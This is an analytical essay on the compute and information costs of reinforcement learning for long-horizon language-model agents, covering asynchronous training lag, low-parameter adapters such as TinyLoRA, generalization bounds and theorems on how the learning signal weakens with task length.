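A coding agent needs a separate computer environment for every attempt, with its own files and programs. Dylan Patel and AJ (2025), in *Scaling Reinforcement Learning*, point out that most environments run on machines without GPUs, which adds a second set of hardware to build and maintain. Graviet, Pešut and colleagues (2026), in *The Rollout Infrastructure Tax in Coding-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, compared four ways of running these environments. Start-up times differed by a factor of up to 110, but the projected machine time for a million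 episodes of 150 steps differed by a factor of only 1.8. Start-up happens once per episode, so it matters less as episodes get longer. The researchers work for Daytona, which sells such environments and so has an interest in the subject.

*Selective Rollout* notes that dropping groups whose attempts all got the same reward saves the 6N FLOP per token of training on them, but not the 2N of generating them. At a 1% pass rate, the hypothetical run would then use about 4.6 × 10²² FLOP, nearly 70% of it for generation. This total is roughly a third of the compute the run would use if no groups were dropped.

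Broken environments cause further losses. *K2-Horizon* (2026) describes dropping the whole group when the infrastructure fails during any one attempt. Failures happen more often in long or tool-heavy episodes, so the remaining attempts would give a biased average. If 1% of attempts fail this way independently, a developer using groups of 16 loses 15% of the groups, and at 5% it loses 56%. Solar Open 2's developers instead kept a group if more than half of its attempts survived, and duplicated good attempts to fill the gaps, which saves compute but adds no information.

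### Clock time

Even with more compute, a long episode takes time, because a model generates tokens one after another. Patel and AJ report that DeepSeek serves its models to users at 20 tokens a second, a slow rate that lets it handle many users at once. At that speed, a million tokens take 14 hours and 100 million take 58 days. Running programs and waiting for experiments add to that time.

If each update has to wait for its episodes to finish, a thousand updates on 12-hour episodes take 12,000 hours, or 500 days. More GPUs let a developer run more episodes side by side, but each episode takes just as long. Larger batches help if the model can learn in fewer updates. The hypothetical run could make 1,000 updates from 160 episodes each, or 100 updates from 1,600 each. With 12-hour episodes, the second plan would take 50 days.

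Twelve hours is a realistic figure for some tasks. In *KLong*, Liu, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained an agent to reproduce research papers and found that a full attempt could take more than twelve hours, "making end-to-end RL infeasible". They therefore stopped attempts at time limits such as two hours. Most attempts then ended at the same moment and had to queue for grading, which left the machines that had produced them idle.

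Episodes in one batch can also differ greatly in length. *WAR* (2026) cites a finding that the longest response in a batch can be tens of times as long as the median, and in simple synchronous training every machine waits for it. Beam's median episode took about 12 minutes, and only 2% took more than an hour. But a batch of 160 such episodes has a 96% chance of including at least one that takes over an hour, assuming their lengths are independent. For about one in five of Beam's updates, at least one episode had taken more than six hours.

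### Asynchronous training

To avoid the waiting, developers run generation and training at the same time on separate GPUs. Finished episodes go into a queue, and the trainer takes whatever is ready and sends out new parameters after each update. *LongCat-Flash-Thinking-2601 Technical Report* (2026) describes such a system, whose queue holds episodes from several versions of the model. Some systems also replace the parameters during an episode. In Beam's training, the episode continued under the new parameters, so one version might write the first part of a program and a later version the rest. This took extra compute, because the model had to reprocess the episode's entire history at the next turn.

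The trainer then learns from tokens that an older version of the model produced. A token's lag is the number of updates since it was produced. Lag averaged five updates in Beam, and Li²SAO allowed at most eight. *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* (2026) shows that lag builds up while an episode runs and again while it waits in the queue. Beam's largest source of lag was the difference between attempts in the same group.

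A limit on lag also limits how often a developer can update the model. If no token's lag can exceed eight updates and an episode takes 12 hours, the developer can make at most one update every hour and a half. A thousand updates then take 63 days instead of 500. The table repeats the calculation for other episode durations and for a lag of 128, which one unusual method tolerates.

| Duration of an episode | 1,000 updates in strict sequence | Lag of up to 8 | Lag of up to 128 |
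| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 hour | 42 days | 5 days | 8 hours |
| 12 hours | 500 days | 63 days | 4 days |
| 1 week | 19 years | 2.4 years | 55 days |

The lag of eight updates comes from the experience of the company General Reasoning. In *Scaling to Long Horizons*, its founders, Taylor and Taylor (2026), consider a lag of up to eight updates normally acceptable, but warn that training would have to stop and wait if episodes took weeks. They suggest training a critic, as one solution, to estimate the result before an episode ends. This avoids the delay but introduces any errors the critic makes.

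### The damage from stale data

A policy gradient assumes that the current model produced the tokens it is learning from. If an older model produced them, the algorithm can correct the mismatch by weighting each token by the ratio of its probability under the current model to its probability under the old one. An exact correction for a whole episode multiplies all those ratios together, which fails for very long episodes. Beam's developers measured an average gap between the two sets of probabilities equivalent to about 0.0003 bits per token. Over a million tokens, that adds up to about 320 bits, so the weight of a typical episode would be around 2⁻³²⁰, or practically zero. About 40% of the gap was present even with fresh parameters, because the generation and training software compute slightly different numbers.

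Developers therefore correct each token separately and accept some error. Solar Open 2's training also excluded any token whose ratio was too far from 1.

Without enough correction, training can collapse. *Stale but Stable* (2026) compares two runs that differed only in their lag setting. The score stayed near 0.30 with a lag of one, but with a lag of eight it reached about 0.34 and then fell to 0.14 by step 449. *An Architecture for Long-Horizon Agents* (2026) describes an AI agent that spent ten days reproducing an earlier result of this kind. Uncorrected training collapsed beyond a certain lag at two model sizes, while corrected training remained stable. *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* found a milder effect on maths problems, where a higher limit on lag slowed early learning.

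These results do not establish a single safe lag. Taylor and Taylor accept a lag of eight, which ruined a run in *Stale but Stable*. Lag is measured in updates, and eight small, well-corrected updates may change a model less than one large update.

Other algorithms may tolerate much staler data. *Asynchrony Is Nearly Free for Evolution Strategies on Long-Horizon LLM Agentic Tasks* (2026) tested evolution strategies, which try random changes to a model's parameters and move towards those that score well. When half the data was fresh and the rest was up to 128 updates old, the final score was 66.4%, compared with 72.7% for training in strict sequence. That loss is not negligible, but the run did not collapse. If the same tolerance carried over to large models and hard tasks, which the experiment does not establish, even week-long episodes would fit into a two-month training run.

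Discarding old data is the simplest protection, but it affects long episodes most. Beam's system dropped episodes that missed a deadline set for each type of task. To avoid wasting a long episode because of a few old tokens, Solar Open 2 recorded the age of each token, kept the episode if enough of it was fresh, and excluded the old tokens from the update. Since these come from the start of the episode, the model gets no direct training on its opening decisions, such as which plan to follow, and those may matter most in a long task.

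## How many bits a new skill needs

The hypothetical run supplies at most about 130,000 bits of reward. That is far too little if a skill takes billions of bits to teach, but more than enough if it takes a few thousand. Researchers have studied how many bits a skill needs by limiting how much of a model can change during training. If a very small change is enough to hold everything the model learns, training cannot have added much information to it.

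### Training a small part of the model

Most of a language model's parameters sit in large matrices (grids of numbers), and full training adjusts every entry. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, freezes each original matrix W and adds the product of two thin matrices, B and A, scaled by a constant γ:

W′ = W + γBA

The rank is the number of columns in B, which equals the number of rows in A. At rank 1, B is a single column and A is a single row, so for a 4,096-by-4,096 matrix, training adjusts 8,192 numbers instead of 16.8 million. The thin matrices together form an adapter.

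Thinking Machines used adapters to train Meta's 8-billion-parameter model Llama-3.1-8B on the school maths problems in GSM8K and the harder ones in MATH. With the best learning rate for each setting, a rank-1 adapter reached the same peak accuracy as full training. It then trained Alibaba's base model Qwen3-8B on a larger and harder set of problems. Adapters of different ranks and full training progressed almost identically, and both led the model to backtrack and check its own work.

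The researchers had predicted this by counting bits. At one bit per attempt, the MATH run could deliver only 320,000 bits, while the rank-1 adapter has 3 million parameters. DeepSeek-R1-Zero trained on 5.3 million episodes, so by the same count it received at most 5.3 million bits, and Thinking Machines predicts that a low-rank adapter could reproduce its results. In supervised training on larger datasets, low-rank adapters ran out of capacity and fell behind full training, so the match in reinforcement learning can't be explained by small adapters always being enough.

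The rank-1 result is still a loose test of the bit count. Thinking Machines cites earlier work in which networks stored about 2 bits per parameter. At that rate, the rank-1 adapter could hold about 6 million bits, so the result could have been the same if the model had absorbed ten bits per attempt instead of one.

### Thirteen parameters

Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, ran a much tighter test. Their method, TinyLoRA, changes each matrix by

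W′ = W + UΣ(v₁P₁ + v₂P₂ + … + vᵤPᵤ)Vᵀ

U, Σ and V describe the main directions in which the original matrix acts, and the P matrices are random. All of these stay fixed, so training adjusts only the numbers v₁ to vᵤ. Many layers can share the same numbers, so the adapter can shrink to a single parameter.

The researchers used reinforcement learning to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on GSM8K's 7,500 problems, with four attempts at each problem and three passes through the set. The model reached 91% with 13 trained parameters of 16 bits each (26 bytes in total) and 95% with 120. Supervised training on worked solutions reached only 83% and 84% at those sizes, and needed updates 100 to 1,000 times larger to match reinforcement learning. The 90,000 attempts could have provided up to 90,000 bits of reward, more than 400 times what the 13 parameters can hold.

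The researchers also trained on about 8,500 harder problems and tested the model on six sets, including the American competitions AIME and AMC. The table gives the percentage of problems solved.

| Trained parameters | GSM8K | MATH500 | AIME24 | AMC23 | Average of all six sets |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 88.2 | 64.6 | 3.3 | 30.0 | 40.3 |
| 13 | 91.8 | 74.6 | 16.0 | 54.5 | 50.1 |
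| 196 | 92.2 | 76.6 | 16.7 | 57.5 | 53.2 |
| All 7.6 billion | 91.7 | 78.2 | 20.0 | 62.5 | 55.2 |

On these figures, training 13 parameters achieves 66% of the average improvement from full training, and training 196 achieves 87%. But the 88.2% for the untrained model conflicts with the paper's text, which gives the untrained score on GSM8K as 76%. The top and bottom rows come from *SimpleRL-Zoo* (Zeng, Huang and colleagues, 2025), which reports them for the base version of Qwen2.5-7B. Morris and colleagues trained the Instruct version, which had already been trained further to follow instructions. The percentages therefore compare models with different starting points, and the true shares could be higher or lower.

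The comparison between 91% for reinforcement learning and 83% for supervised training does not depend on the baseline, but a base model that solves 88% of GSM8K without any reinforcement learning has little left to learn about school maths. Morris and colleagues suggest that the model already had the knowledge and that training mainly changed its style, for instance by making it write longer solutions. They also cite a finding that reinforcement learning can work with a single training problem under certain settings. That is hard to explain if training has to supply the mathematics, because the reward stops carrying information once the model reliably solves the problem.

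Qwen may also be an unusually favourable case. Some researchers suspect that its pre-training data included problems similar to the test questions, in which case a tiny adapter might partly be helping it recall memorised material. Llama models barely improved with fewer than five trained parameters, and reached 85% on GSM8K with about 500. Those 500 parameters are 8,000 bits, far more than 208 but still small compared with the reward information in an ordinary training run.

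### Updates that fit in a kilobyte

A mathematical guarantee gives a more careful measure of an update's size. Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, calculated how well a trained model must do on new problems of the kind it trained on. If C bits describe everything that training changed, and the training set contains m problems, the main penalty to subtract from the model's accuracy on the training set is approximately

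√(C × ln 2 / 2m)

The penalty is small when the description is short, because there are few short descriptions and one of them is unlikely to fit the training problems by luck. The researchers trained 3,984 parameters, rounded each to one of five values and compressed the result. The update to Qwen3.5-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters, came to 3,426 bits for programming, 3,710 for general knowledge, 7,726 for maths and 7,987 for database queries. The largest is just under a kilobyte. For maths, with 456,285 problems, the formula gives a penalty of about 8 percentage points.

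The guaranteed accuracies were 9 to 51 points above the base model's measured accuracy in the four areas. A standard adapter is too large to give a useful guarantee. *Provable Generalization Bounds for RLVR at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (2026), a companion post from Bridgewater AIA Labs, estimates that the update must be more than 500 times smaller than a rank-1 adapter.

To find these small updates, Zhu and colleagues first trained a rank-64 adapter by reinforcement learning, then trained the small adapter by on-policy distillation, in which the larger model scored every token. When they applied reinforcement learning directly to the small adapter, the guarantees were about 15% lower. A skill can therefore have a short description even if rewards are not a good way to find it.

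Cost depends more on the number of attempts than on the size of the finished update. The table applies the attempt counts from four runs to the hypothetical model, assuming a million tokens per attempt.

| Training run | Attempts | Size of the update | FLOP for the hypothetical model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, school maths | 90,000 | 208 bits | 7.2 × 10²² |
| Qwen3.5-4B, maths | 102,400, before distillation | 7,726 bits, after distillation | 8.2 × 10²² |
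| Llama-3.1-8B, harder maths | 320,000 | 3 million parameters | 2.6 × 10²³ |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 5.3 million | Whole model | 4.2 × 10²⁴ |

Even as many attempts as R1-Zero made would take only a fifth of the compute Epoch AI estimates for GPT-4. At 100 million tokens per attempt, the same number of attempts would take 4.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, close to the estimate for Grok-3. These figures assume that a long task needs no more attempts than a maths problem, which may well be false.

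### Why a few bits can do so much

The July 2026 reply to Ord and Patel explains these results by arguing that all of a reward's few bits concern the task, while the useful bits in pre-training are mixed with many irrelevant ones. The reply also points out that reinforcement learning often produces large gains within ten updates, which looks impossible if bits are so scarce. But each update in Zhu and colleagues' setup used 512 attempts, so ten updates could supply up to 5,120 bits, more than the 3,426 that describe the finished programming update.

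In the hypothetical run, next-token prediction supplies 4.9 million times as much information per FLOP as reinforcement learning. The two methods would supply equal amounts of useful information per FLOP only if just one bit in 4.9 million of the text's information concerned the task, or about one bit per 1.6 million tokens. That seems too low for ordinary text, which contains plenty of reasoning and programming, and much too low for text that developers choose because it resembles the task. It becomes more plausible late in pre-training, when the model has already learned most of what the text can teach about the task.

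The reply's main evidence is that models trained to imitate their own successful attempts perform worse. According to the reply, this is because irrelevant tokens swamp the signal during imitation. However, a policy gradient also adjusts the probability of every token in a successful attempt, and in its oldest form, with rewards of 1 and 0, failures also produce no update. If both methods take one step on fresh attempts, their updates are identical apart from a scaling factor.

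GRPO's advantages push in the same direction on average, but usually with less random variation. If imitation does worse in practice, this is probably because it ignores failures, lacks a baseline or trains repeatedly on old attempts. None of these reasons concerns how relevant the tokens are, so the comparison is weak support for the reply's explanation.

Morris and colleagues' supervised results are better evidence for it. Their model imitated solutions that someone else had written, which contain a lot of information about wording and layout that doesn't affect the answer. Supervised training doesn't separate the features that matter from those that don't. With repeated attempts and rewards, features that lead to correct answers are consistently associated with high rewards, while the effects of irrelevant features tend to cancel out. An adapter with 13 parameters has no room for irrelevant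 detail, which would explain why supervised training did so much worse at that size. The researchers caution that training on a model's own outputs may behave differently.

### Skills the base model nearly has

The July reply accepts that reinforcement learning works only when the required behaviour is a few bits away from what the base model already does. One way to measure that distance is to count the bits needed to pick out the model's successful attempts. This equals the information in a single pass, which is 2 bits at a 25% pass rate and 6.6 bits at 1%.

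Suppose each of the 10,000 tasks in the hypothetical run needs a separate correction. At a 25% pass rate, the corrections take 20,000 bits, and the rewards supply up to 130,000. At a 1% pass rate, the corrections take 66,000 bits but the rewards supply at most 13,000, so the run could succeed only if the tasks share most of what the model has to learn, such as a habit of testing its code before submitting it. A shared habit takes few bits to teach because the model can learn it once and use it on every task.

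Facts, by contrast, can take far more attempts to learn by trial and error than their bit count suggests. Suppose a model has to learn 10,000 words of an invented language, each with 10,000 equally likely meanings. That takes 13.3 bits per word, or 133,000 bits in total, about as much as the hypothetical run supplies. But a model that guesses meanings and learns only whether each guess was right needs about 5,000 guesses per word on average, even if it never repeats a guess. Learning the full vocabulary would take about 50 million attempts. With a word list, the model could see each answer directly.

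A small number of bits can therefore take a lot of compute to obtain. Suppose the hypothetical model succeeds at a task once in a million attempts. Singling out a success takes only 20 bits, but generating a million attempts of a million tokens each takes 2 × 10²³ FLOP, which is more than the whole run uses, and yields one success on average. Mid-training can reduce the compute needed by raising the pass rate first.

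### New abilities or more reliable ones

Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning ever teaches a model something new. They usually test this with pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts. If training raises pass@1 but the base model catches up when both models get hundreds of attempts, training has mostly made existing solutions more frequent. If the trained model still solves more problems at large k, it may have gained an ability.

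Several studies from 2025 found that the base model catches up with the trained model. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) reviews this work and calls the question open. In the studies it cites, base models already backtracked and checked their answers, and reinforcement learning made their solutions less varied. Its subtitle, "A Few Decisions the Base Model Would Not Make", suggests a middle position. If training changes only a few decisions in each solution, a small update could plausibly encode the change, even when the effect on the result is large.

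Zeng and colleagues found the opposite for Mistral-Small-24B. On two sets of competition problems, the trained model stayed 13 to 30 points ahead of the base model at every k tested, up to 128. The share of its solutions that included backtracking and checking rose from almost none to about half. That share hardly changed in the larger Qwen models, which already backtracked and checked before training. Part of the disagreement may come from the choice of base model, since many of the studies use Qwen.

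The tests at large k also have a weakness, because a base model can catch up with the trained model partly by luck. Answers in the AIME competition are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing has a 12% chance of finding the right one in 128 attempts and a 63% chance in 1,000. The base model can also catch up because its attempts are more varied, even if the trained model reasons better. Both effects make pass@k weaker evidence that reinforcement learning doesn't teach new abilities, though neither shows that it does.

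*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that the limit comes from how developers usually choose problems, and that a curriculum can take a model beyond what its base version could do. Standard training gets no signal from problems the model never solves, which are the ones that most need new ways of reasoning. A curriculum could work if learning to solve one set of problems raises the pass rate on slightly harder ones from zero to a useful level.

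Zhu and colleagues also describe their results as evidence of new capabilities. In their guarantees, they compare the trained model's single-attempt accuracy with the base model's, so the gains could equally come from greater reliability. For database queries, the training reward was −1 for a badly formatted answer, so some of the gain may come from learning the format.

For long tasks, the distinction matters less than it seems. If a task has 30 steps and a model gets each one right 80% of the time, it completes the whole task in about one attempt in 800. At 99% per step, it succeeds 74% of the time. Training has only made the steps more reliable, but the model now usually completes a task it almost never finished before.

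### Will the gains be narrow?

In his essay for Oxford AIGI, Ord accepts that reinforcement learning has produced large gains in mathematics and programming, but points out that companies chose to train on those subjects. Pre-training from GPT-3 to GPT-4 produced many abilities that the developers discovered only after release. He expects fewer such surprises from reinforcement learning, so a higher benchmark score would be weaker evidence of improvement in other areas.

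The published evidence on transfer is mixed. Zeng and colleagues trained models only on maths and report strong generalisation to tests of general knowledge, science and instruction following. Zhu and colleagues tested each of their four specialised models in the other three areas, and nine of the twelve resulting guarantees were above the base model's accuracy. Training on maths helped most, with a guarantee on general knowledge 25.9 points above the base model. The model trained on database queries did worst, with a guarantee on maths about 4 points below the base model.

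These results count against a strong version of Ord's prediction, in which training on one subject does nothing for others. They are weaker evidence about new knowledge. The largest transfer may partly reflect a shared format, since the maths and general-knowledge tests both required the final answer in a box. All four areas also use short questions with checkable answers, while Ord is mainly concerned with long tasks, where each bit takes far more compute to learn.

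Developers could still broaden a model's skills by training it on more subjects. Zhu and colleagues used about 100,000 attempts in each area, so a hundred areas would take about 10 million attempts. At a million tokens per attempt, the hypothetical model would need 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about 40% of the GPT-4 estimate. At 100 million tokens per attempt, it would need almost twice the Grok-3 estimate, and a developer would probably have to choose which areas to cover. Each area would also need its own tasks and ways of checking the results, whereas pre-training covered thousands of subjects without anyone having to select them.

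## How the signal weakens as tasks get longer

The cost estimates for episodes of a million or 100 million tokens assumed that a long task takes no more episodes to learn than a maths problem. Longer tasks can need more, because the model passes them less often and each result leaves more uncertainty about which choice caused it. Counting one bit per episode misses both effects, since it reflects only the extra compute that a longer episode takes. Under simple assumptions, uncertainty about which choice mattered raises the number of episodes needed in proportion to task length, while the falling pass rate raises it exponentially.

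### One multiplier for every choice

Because a policy gradient applies one advantage, A, to a whole episode, its update for an episode of n steps is proportional to

A × (g₁ + g₂ + … + gₙ)

where each g is the push towards repeating one step. If a step has no effect on the result, its g gets a positive A in some episodes and a negative A in others, which adds noise to every batch.

Suppose an episode in the hypothetical run has 100 steps, four of the 16 attempts pass, and at each step eight attempts take one option and eight take another. Even if a choice has no effect, there is an 8% chance that all four passing attempts took the same option. If only one of the 100 choices matters, about eight of the other 99 will look decisive by luck, and the update will reinforce them as strongly as a choice that did decide the result. Different choices will look decisive by luck on the next task, so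 the noise shrinks relative to the signal as episodes accumulate.

If only one step matters, and the g terms are uncorrelated and about equally large, the update's mean stays the same as n grows, but its variance grows in proportion to n. The signal-to-noise ratio, which is the mean divided by the standard deviation, therefore falls as 1/√n. Averaging over M episodes raises the ratio by a factor of √M, so a 100-step task needs about 100 times as many episodes as a one-step task to reach the same ratio.

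In *From Reasoning to Agentic*, a survey of 69 papers on credit assignment, Zhang (2026) estimates that 100 turns make the signal-to-noise ratio roughly 100 times worse. By the definition above, the ratio would be only 10 times worse, while the variance would be 100 times larger. Zhang also warns that no universal multiplier links horizon to variance, because variance depends on the baseline, on how the updates for different actions correlate and on which episodes the model produces.

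The warning is better supported than the estimate. If many steps matter, the signal grows along with the noise. Tokens are also a poor measure of the number of choices, since a token the model was almost certain to produce has a g close to zero and adds little noise. By Zhang's figures, a school maths problem takes 200 to 800 tokens and 3 to 10 reasoning steps, while a software task from SWE-bench takes 100,000 to 500,000 tokens or more and 20 to 100 or more turns. The number of decision points therefore rises only about tenfold while the token count rises several hundredfold.

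### Falling pass rates

If a task has n stages and the model passes each one independently with probability p, it passes the whole task with probability pⁿ, so doubling the number of stages squares the pass rate.

In the hypothetical run, the model passes 25% of its million-token tasks. If such a task has ten stages, the model passes each stage about 87% of the time. The table shows what happens if tasks have more stages of the same kind.

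| Tokens per episode | Pass rate | Average bits per episode | Chance that 16 attempts all agree | Tokens generated per success |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 million | 25% | 0.81 | 1% | 4 million |
| 2 million | 6.3% | 0.34 | 36% | 32 million |
| 4 million | 0.39% | 0.037 | 94% | 1 billion |
| 10 million | 0.0001% | 0.00002 | Over 99.99% | 10 trillion |

Making the task ten times as long reduces the information per token by a factor of about 400,000. A factor of 10 comes from the longer episode, and the remaining factor of about 40,000 comes from the lower pass rate. At ten million tokens per episode, generating enough attempts for one success would take about 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a tenth of Epoch AI's estimate for training GPT-4.

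### A theorem on signal and noise

In *Long-Horizon Language Model Reinforcement Learning via Progressive Point Matching*, Fu, Frans and colleagues (2026) derive how falling pass rates affect a policy gradient. They assume that each stage of a task gets one turn and that the language model passes each stage independently with the same probability p. The reward is 1 if the model passes every stage and 0 otherwise.

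Let x stand for the push that one stage's tokens give to the parameters along some fixed direction. On average x is zero. Let μ be the average of x when counting only the cases where the model passes that stage and entering zero for the rest. The update is the sum of all n pushes if the episode passes, and zero if it fails. For large n this gives:

average update = n μ pⁿ⁻¹

variance of the update ≈ n² μ² pⁿ⁻²

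signal-to-noise ratio ≈ pⁿᐟ²

The ratio grows with the square root of the number of episodes, so keeping it constant requires a number of episodes proportional to 1/pⁿ. The average number of attempts per success is also 1/pⁿ, shown here for several values.

| Pass rate per stage | 10 stages | 30 stages | 100 stages |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 80% | 9 | 808 | 5 billion |
| 90% | 3 | 24 | 38,000 |
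| 95% | 1.7 | 4.7 | 169 |
| 99% | 1.1 | 1.4 | 2.7 |

This exponential growth comes from the rarity of passing episodes, not from credit assignment. A pass requires every stage to succeed, so it is correct to reinforce every stage of a passing episode. Under the same assumptions, the signal-to-noise ratio among passing episodes alone improves with length, as √n. Subtracting the average reward as a baseline does not change the exponential scaling.

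The theorem also covers a reward equal to the share of stages passed, applied to the whole episode. Under some conditions on how the stages depend on each other, the ratio falls only as 1/√n, so the number of episodes needed grows in proportion to n. Failing one stage no longer cancels the reward for the others, but a single number still multiplies every stage, so the noise from credit assignment remains. With a separate reward for each stage, the ratio grows as √n if the stages are independent puzzles and stays constant if each stage requires the one before. Fu and colleagues also tested these predictions in training, on tasks with built-in checkpoints.

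### Recovery, uneven tasks and improvement

The formula pⁿ doesn't account for agents detecting and fixing their own mistakes, which they often do. Suppose a model passes each stage 90% of the time, detects 80% of its failures and gets one more try at those. It then passes each stage 97.2% of the time. Over 30 stages, its pass rate rises from 4% to 43%, and over 100 stages from 0.003% to 6%. The retries add only about 8% to the number of stage attempts. The pass rate still falls exponentially, but at a rate set by the mistakes the model cannot detect or undo. If it could detect every mistake and retry without limit, its pass rate would stay near 100% and token use would grow in proportion to the task's length.

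Treating all tasks as equally hard also exaggerates the effect. If the model passes each stage 99% of the time in half the tasks and 80% of the time in the other half, the average pass rate per stage is 89.5%. Raising that average to the 30th power gives a pass rate of 3.6% for a 30-stage task. The true average is 37%, because the model passes 74% of the easier tasks and almost none of the harder ones. However, most of the learning signal would come from the easier tasks.

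The theorem describes a single update at a fixed p, but training raises p. With 30 stages, an improvement from 80% to 81% per stage multiplies the pass rate for the whole task by 1.45. Suppose training repeatedly halves the failure rate per stage, so that the pass rate per stage rises from 80% to 90%, then 95%, then 97.5%, and each improvement requires the same number of successes. Each success takes an average of 808 attempts at 80%, 24 at 90% and 4.7 at 95%. Over 95% of the attempts go into the first improvement, so the total number of attempts depends mostly on how reliable the model is when training on the long task begins.

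### When a final score is enough

Other theoretical work reaches much more optimistic conclusions. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, consider a fixed collection of recorded episodes, each with only a total score. They find step scores whose sums match the totals as closely as possible, and then train on those estimates as if someone had scored every step. They prove that the resulting error is at most about

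H^(3/2) × √(C × log(number of candidate reward functions) / number of episodes)

where H is the number of steps. For a given error, the number of episodes therefore grows as H³C. Jia and colleagues conclude that learning from outcomes is statistically no harder than learning from step scores, up to polynomial factors in the horizon.

C measures how well the recorded episodes cover what a better model would do. For each step, situation and action, divide how often the better model would reach that situation and take that action by how often this happened in the data. C is the largest of these ratios. Suppose the model that produced the data passes each stage 90% of the time and the better model always passes. If the stages are independent puzzles and the score is the number solved, the better model makes the right choice about 1.1 times as often, so C is about 1.1 however many puzzles there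 are.

An all-or-nothing reward changes this, because the last stage can earn the reward only if every earlier stage went right. "No mistakes so far" and "one mistake so far" therefore have to count as different situations. The better model finishes a 30-stage task without a mistake 24 times as often as the recorded one, and a 100-stage task 38,000 times as often. These ratios are the values of 1/pⁿ in the previous table. The polynomial bound is consistent with the exponential growth that Fu and colleagues derive, because C grows exponentially in their setting.

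Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*, extend the analysis to a learner that generates its own episodes. They prove that the number of episodes needed is at most proportional to the product of H³, coverability, and the complexity of the functions being learned. Coverability measures how hard it is for any single collection of data to cover everything that the policies under consideration might do. Their bound is only about H times larger than a comparable bound for step scores.

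Coverability can depend heavily on how many situations count as different. In a task with 20 yes-or-no choices, if the learner only has to distinguish "still on track" from "off track" at each step, there are two situations and two actions, so coverability is at most 4. If every possible history counts as a different situation, it can reach 2²⁰, or about a million. A language model's situation is formally the entire text so far, which resembles the second case. The guarantee becomes useful only if many different texts amount to the same situation and the learner can recognise this.

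The algorithm in this proof is also very different from a policy gradient. It searches all the candidate reward and value functions for the most optimistic combination that still fits the data, then tries the corresponding behaviour. Chen and colleagues call this type of search computationally inefficient. They also show that learning the reward function first and exploring afterwards can fail completely in the worst case, because the learner may get stuck in a region that yields no useful data.

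In one problem from the same paper, a learner with step scores needs a number of episodes proportional to d², where d is the number of dimensions in the reward function, while a learner with only outcomes needs a number exponential in d. Every episode has just two steps, so the example shows that combining two rewards into one total can make learning extremely hard even when the task is short. It is not evidence that difficulty grows exponentially with task length.

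### How far back a result reaches

Emadi (2026), in *The Critical Horizon*, asks how many results a learner needs to tell whether an early step was good or bad. The learner sees every step but has no labels to show which were correct. Each later step makes a good early step harder to distinguish from a bad one, because either can still lead to success or failure. Emadi measures this loss with a coefficient η, the largest share of the statistical difference between the two that can remain after one step. If each step has a 5% chance of turning a good situation bad and the same chance of doing the reverse, η is 0.81.

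For a step that comes k steps before the end, the number of results needed is at least about

1 / (ηᵏ × Δ²)

where Δ² measures the initial difference between the situations after a good step and a bad one. With η at 0.9 and Δ² at 0.1, a million results can reveal something about steps up to 110 steps before the end. With η at 0.7, they reach back only 32 steps. Doubling the number of results extends the reach by 6.6 steps in the first case. The hypothetical run's 160,000 results would reach back about 92 steps.

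Emadi uses the bound to explain why value functions, which are learned estimates of an episode's eventual reward, can give nearly constant predictions for early steps. But the bound covers only the information in the outcomes. A pre-trained model may already recognise a bad step from its content, such as a command that deletes the wrong file, without inferring this from thousands of outcomes.

A step whose effect is this hard to detect may not matter much. A million results are enough to detect a difference in pass rate of roughly a tenth of a percentage point, so any single step beyond the critical horizon changes the pass rate by less than that. When the signal weakens because the model usually repairs early mistakes, failing to learn from one of them does little harm, though many small effects can add up.

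The problem is more serious when later failures cause the blurring. In a chain of stages with no recovery, η equals p, the pass rate per stage. An early mistake is fatal, but a good start also seldom leads to a pass, so the results barely distinguish the two. Their pass rates may differ by only a tenth of a percentage point, which may be the whole pass rate after a good start. In this case, Emadi's bound grows at the same exponential rate as the number of episodes in Fu and colleagues' theorem. As training makes the later stages more reliable, η rises and the results give more information about the early ones.

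### Which conditions fit an agent

The table compares the four results.

| Result | Type of learning | Growth in the number of episodes | Condition for exponential growth |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fu and colleagues | Policy gradient with an all-or-nothing reward | 1/pⁿ | The pass rate per stage stays fixed below 100% as stages are added |
| Jia and colleagues | Recorded episodes with total scores | H³ × C | The data rarely include situations that a better model would reach |
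| Chen and colleagues | New episodes chosen by an idealised exploration algorithm | H³ × coverability | The number of situations that matter grows exponentially |
| Emadi | Judging an unlabelled step from final results | (1/η)ᵏ | Later steps keep blurring the difference at a constant rate |

Emadi notes that Jia and colleagues' result does not apply in his setting, because the coverage measure, C, grows exponentially with the horizon. An agent's pass rate gives a simple way to judge whether it is closer to Emadi's case or to Jia and colleagues'. If a model passes 25% of its attempts, a model that produced only the successful ones, in the same proportions, would produce each of them four times as often. C is then at most 4, whether the episode has ten steps or ten thousand. The signal-to-noise ratio in Fu and colleagues' theorem also stops falling if pⁿ stays at 25% as n grows, which requires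 the model to become more reliable at each stage.

The optimistic results therefore fit an agent that already passes a reasonable share of its long tasks and needs to pass them more often, while the pessimistic ones fit a model that developers move straight from tasks it can do to much longer ones with no intermediate reward. Fu and colleagues' theorem analyses the algorithm closest to current practice, a policy gradient, but it assumes that every mistake is final, which fits less well when an agent can rerun its tests.

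Polynomial growth can still be steep. A bound proportional to H³ allows a task with ten times as many steps to need 1,000 times as many episodes, each of which also takes more computation. These bounds are upper limits for the worst problems that meet the conditions, so actual training may need far fewer episodes.

### What experiments have measured

An older experiment isolates the noise from credit assignment. In *Scaling laws for single-agent reinforcement learning*, Hilton, Tang and Schulman (2023) trained small networks to label handwritten digits, with an immediate reward of 1 for each correct label. They then lengthened the horizon by also crediting each label with the rewards for later digits, with less weight on more distant ones. Because the digits were independent, the later rewards added only noise, and the task itself got no harder.

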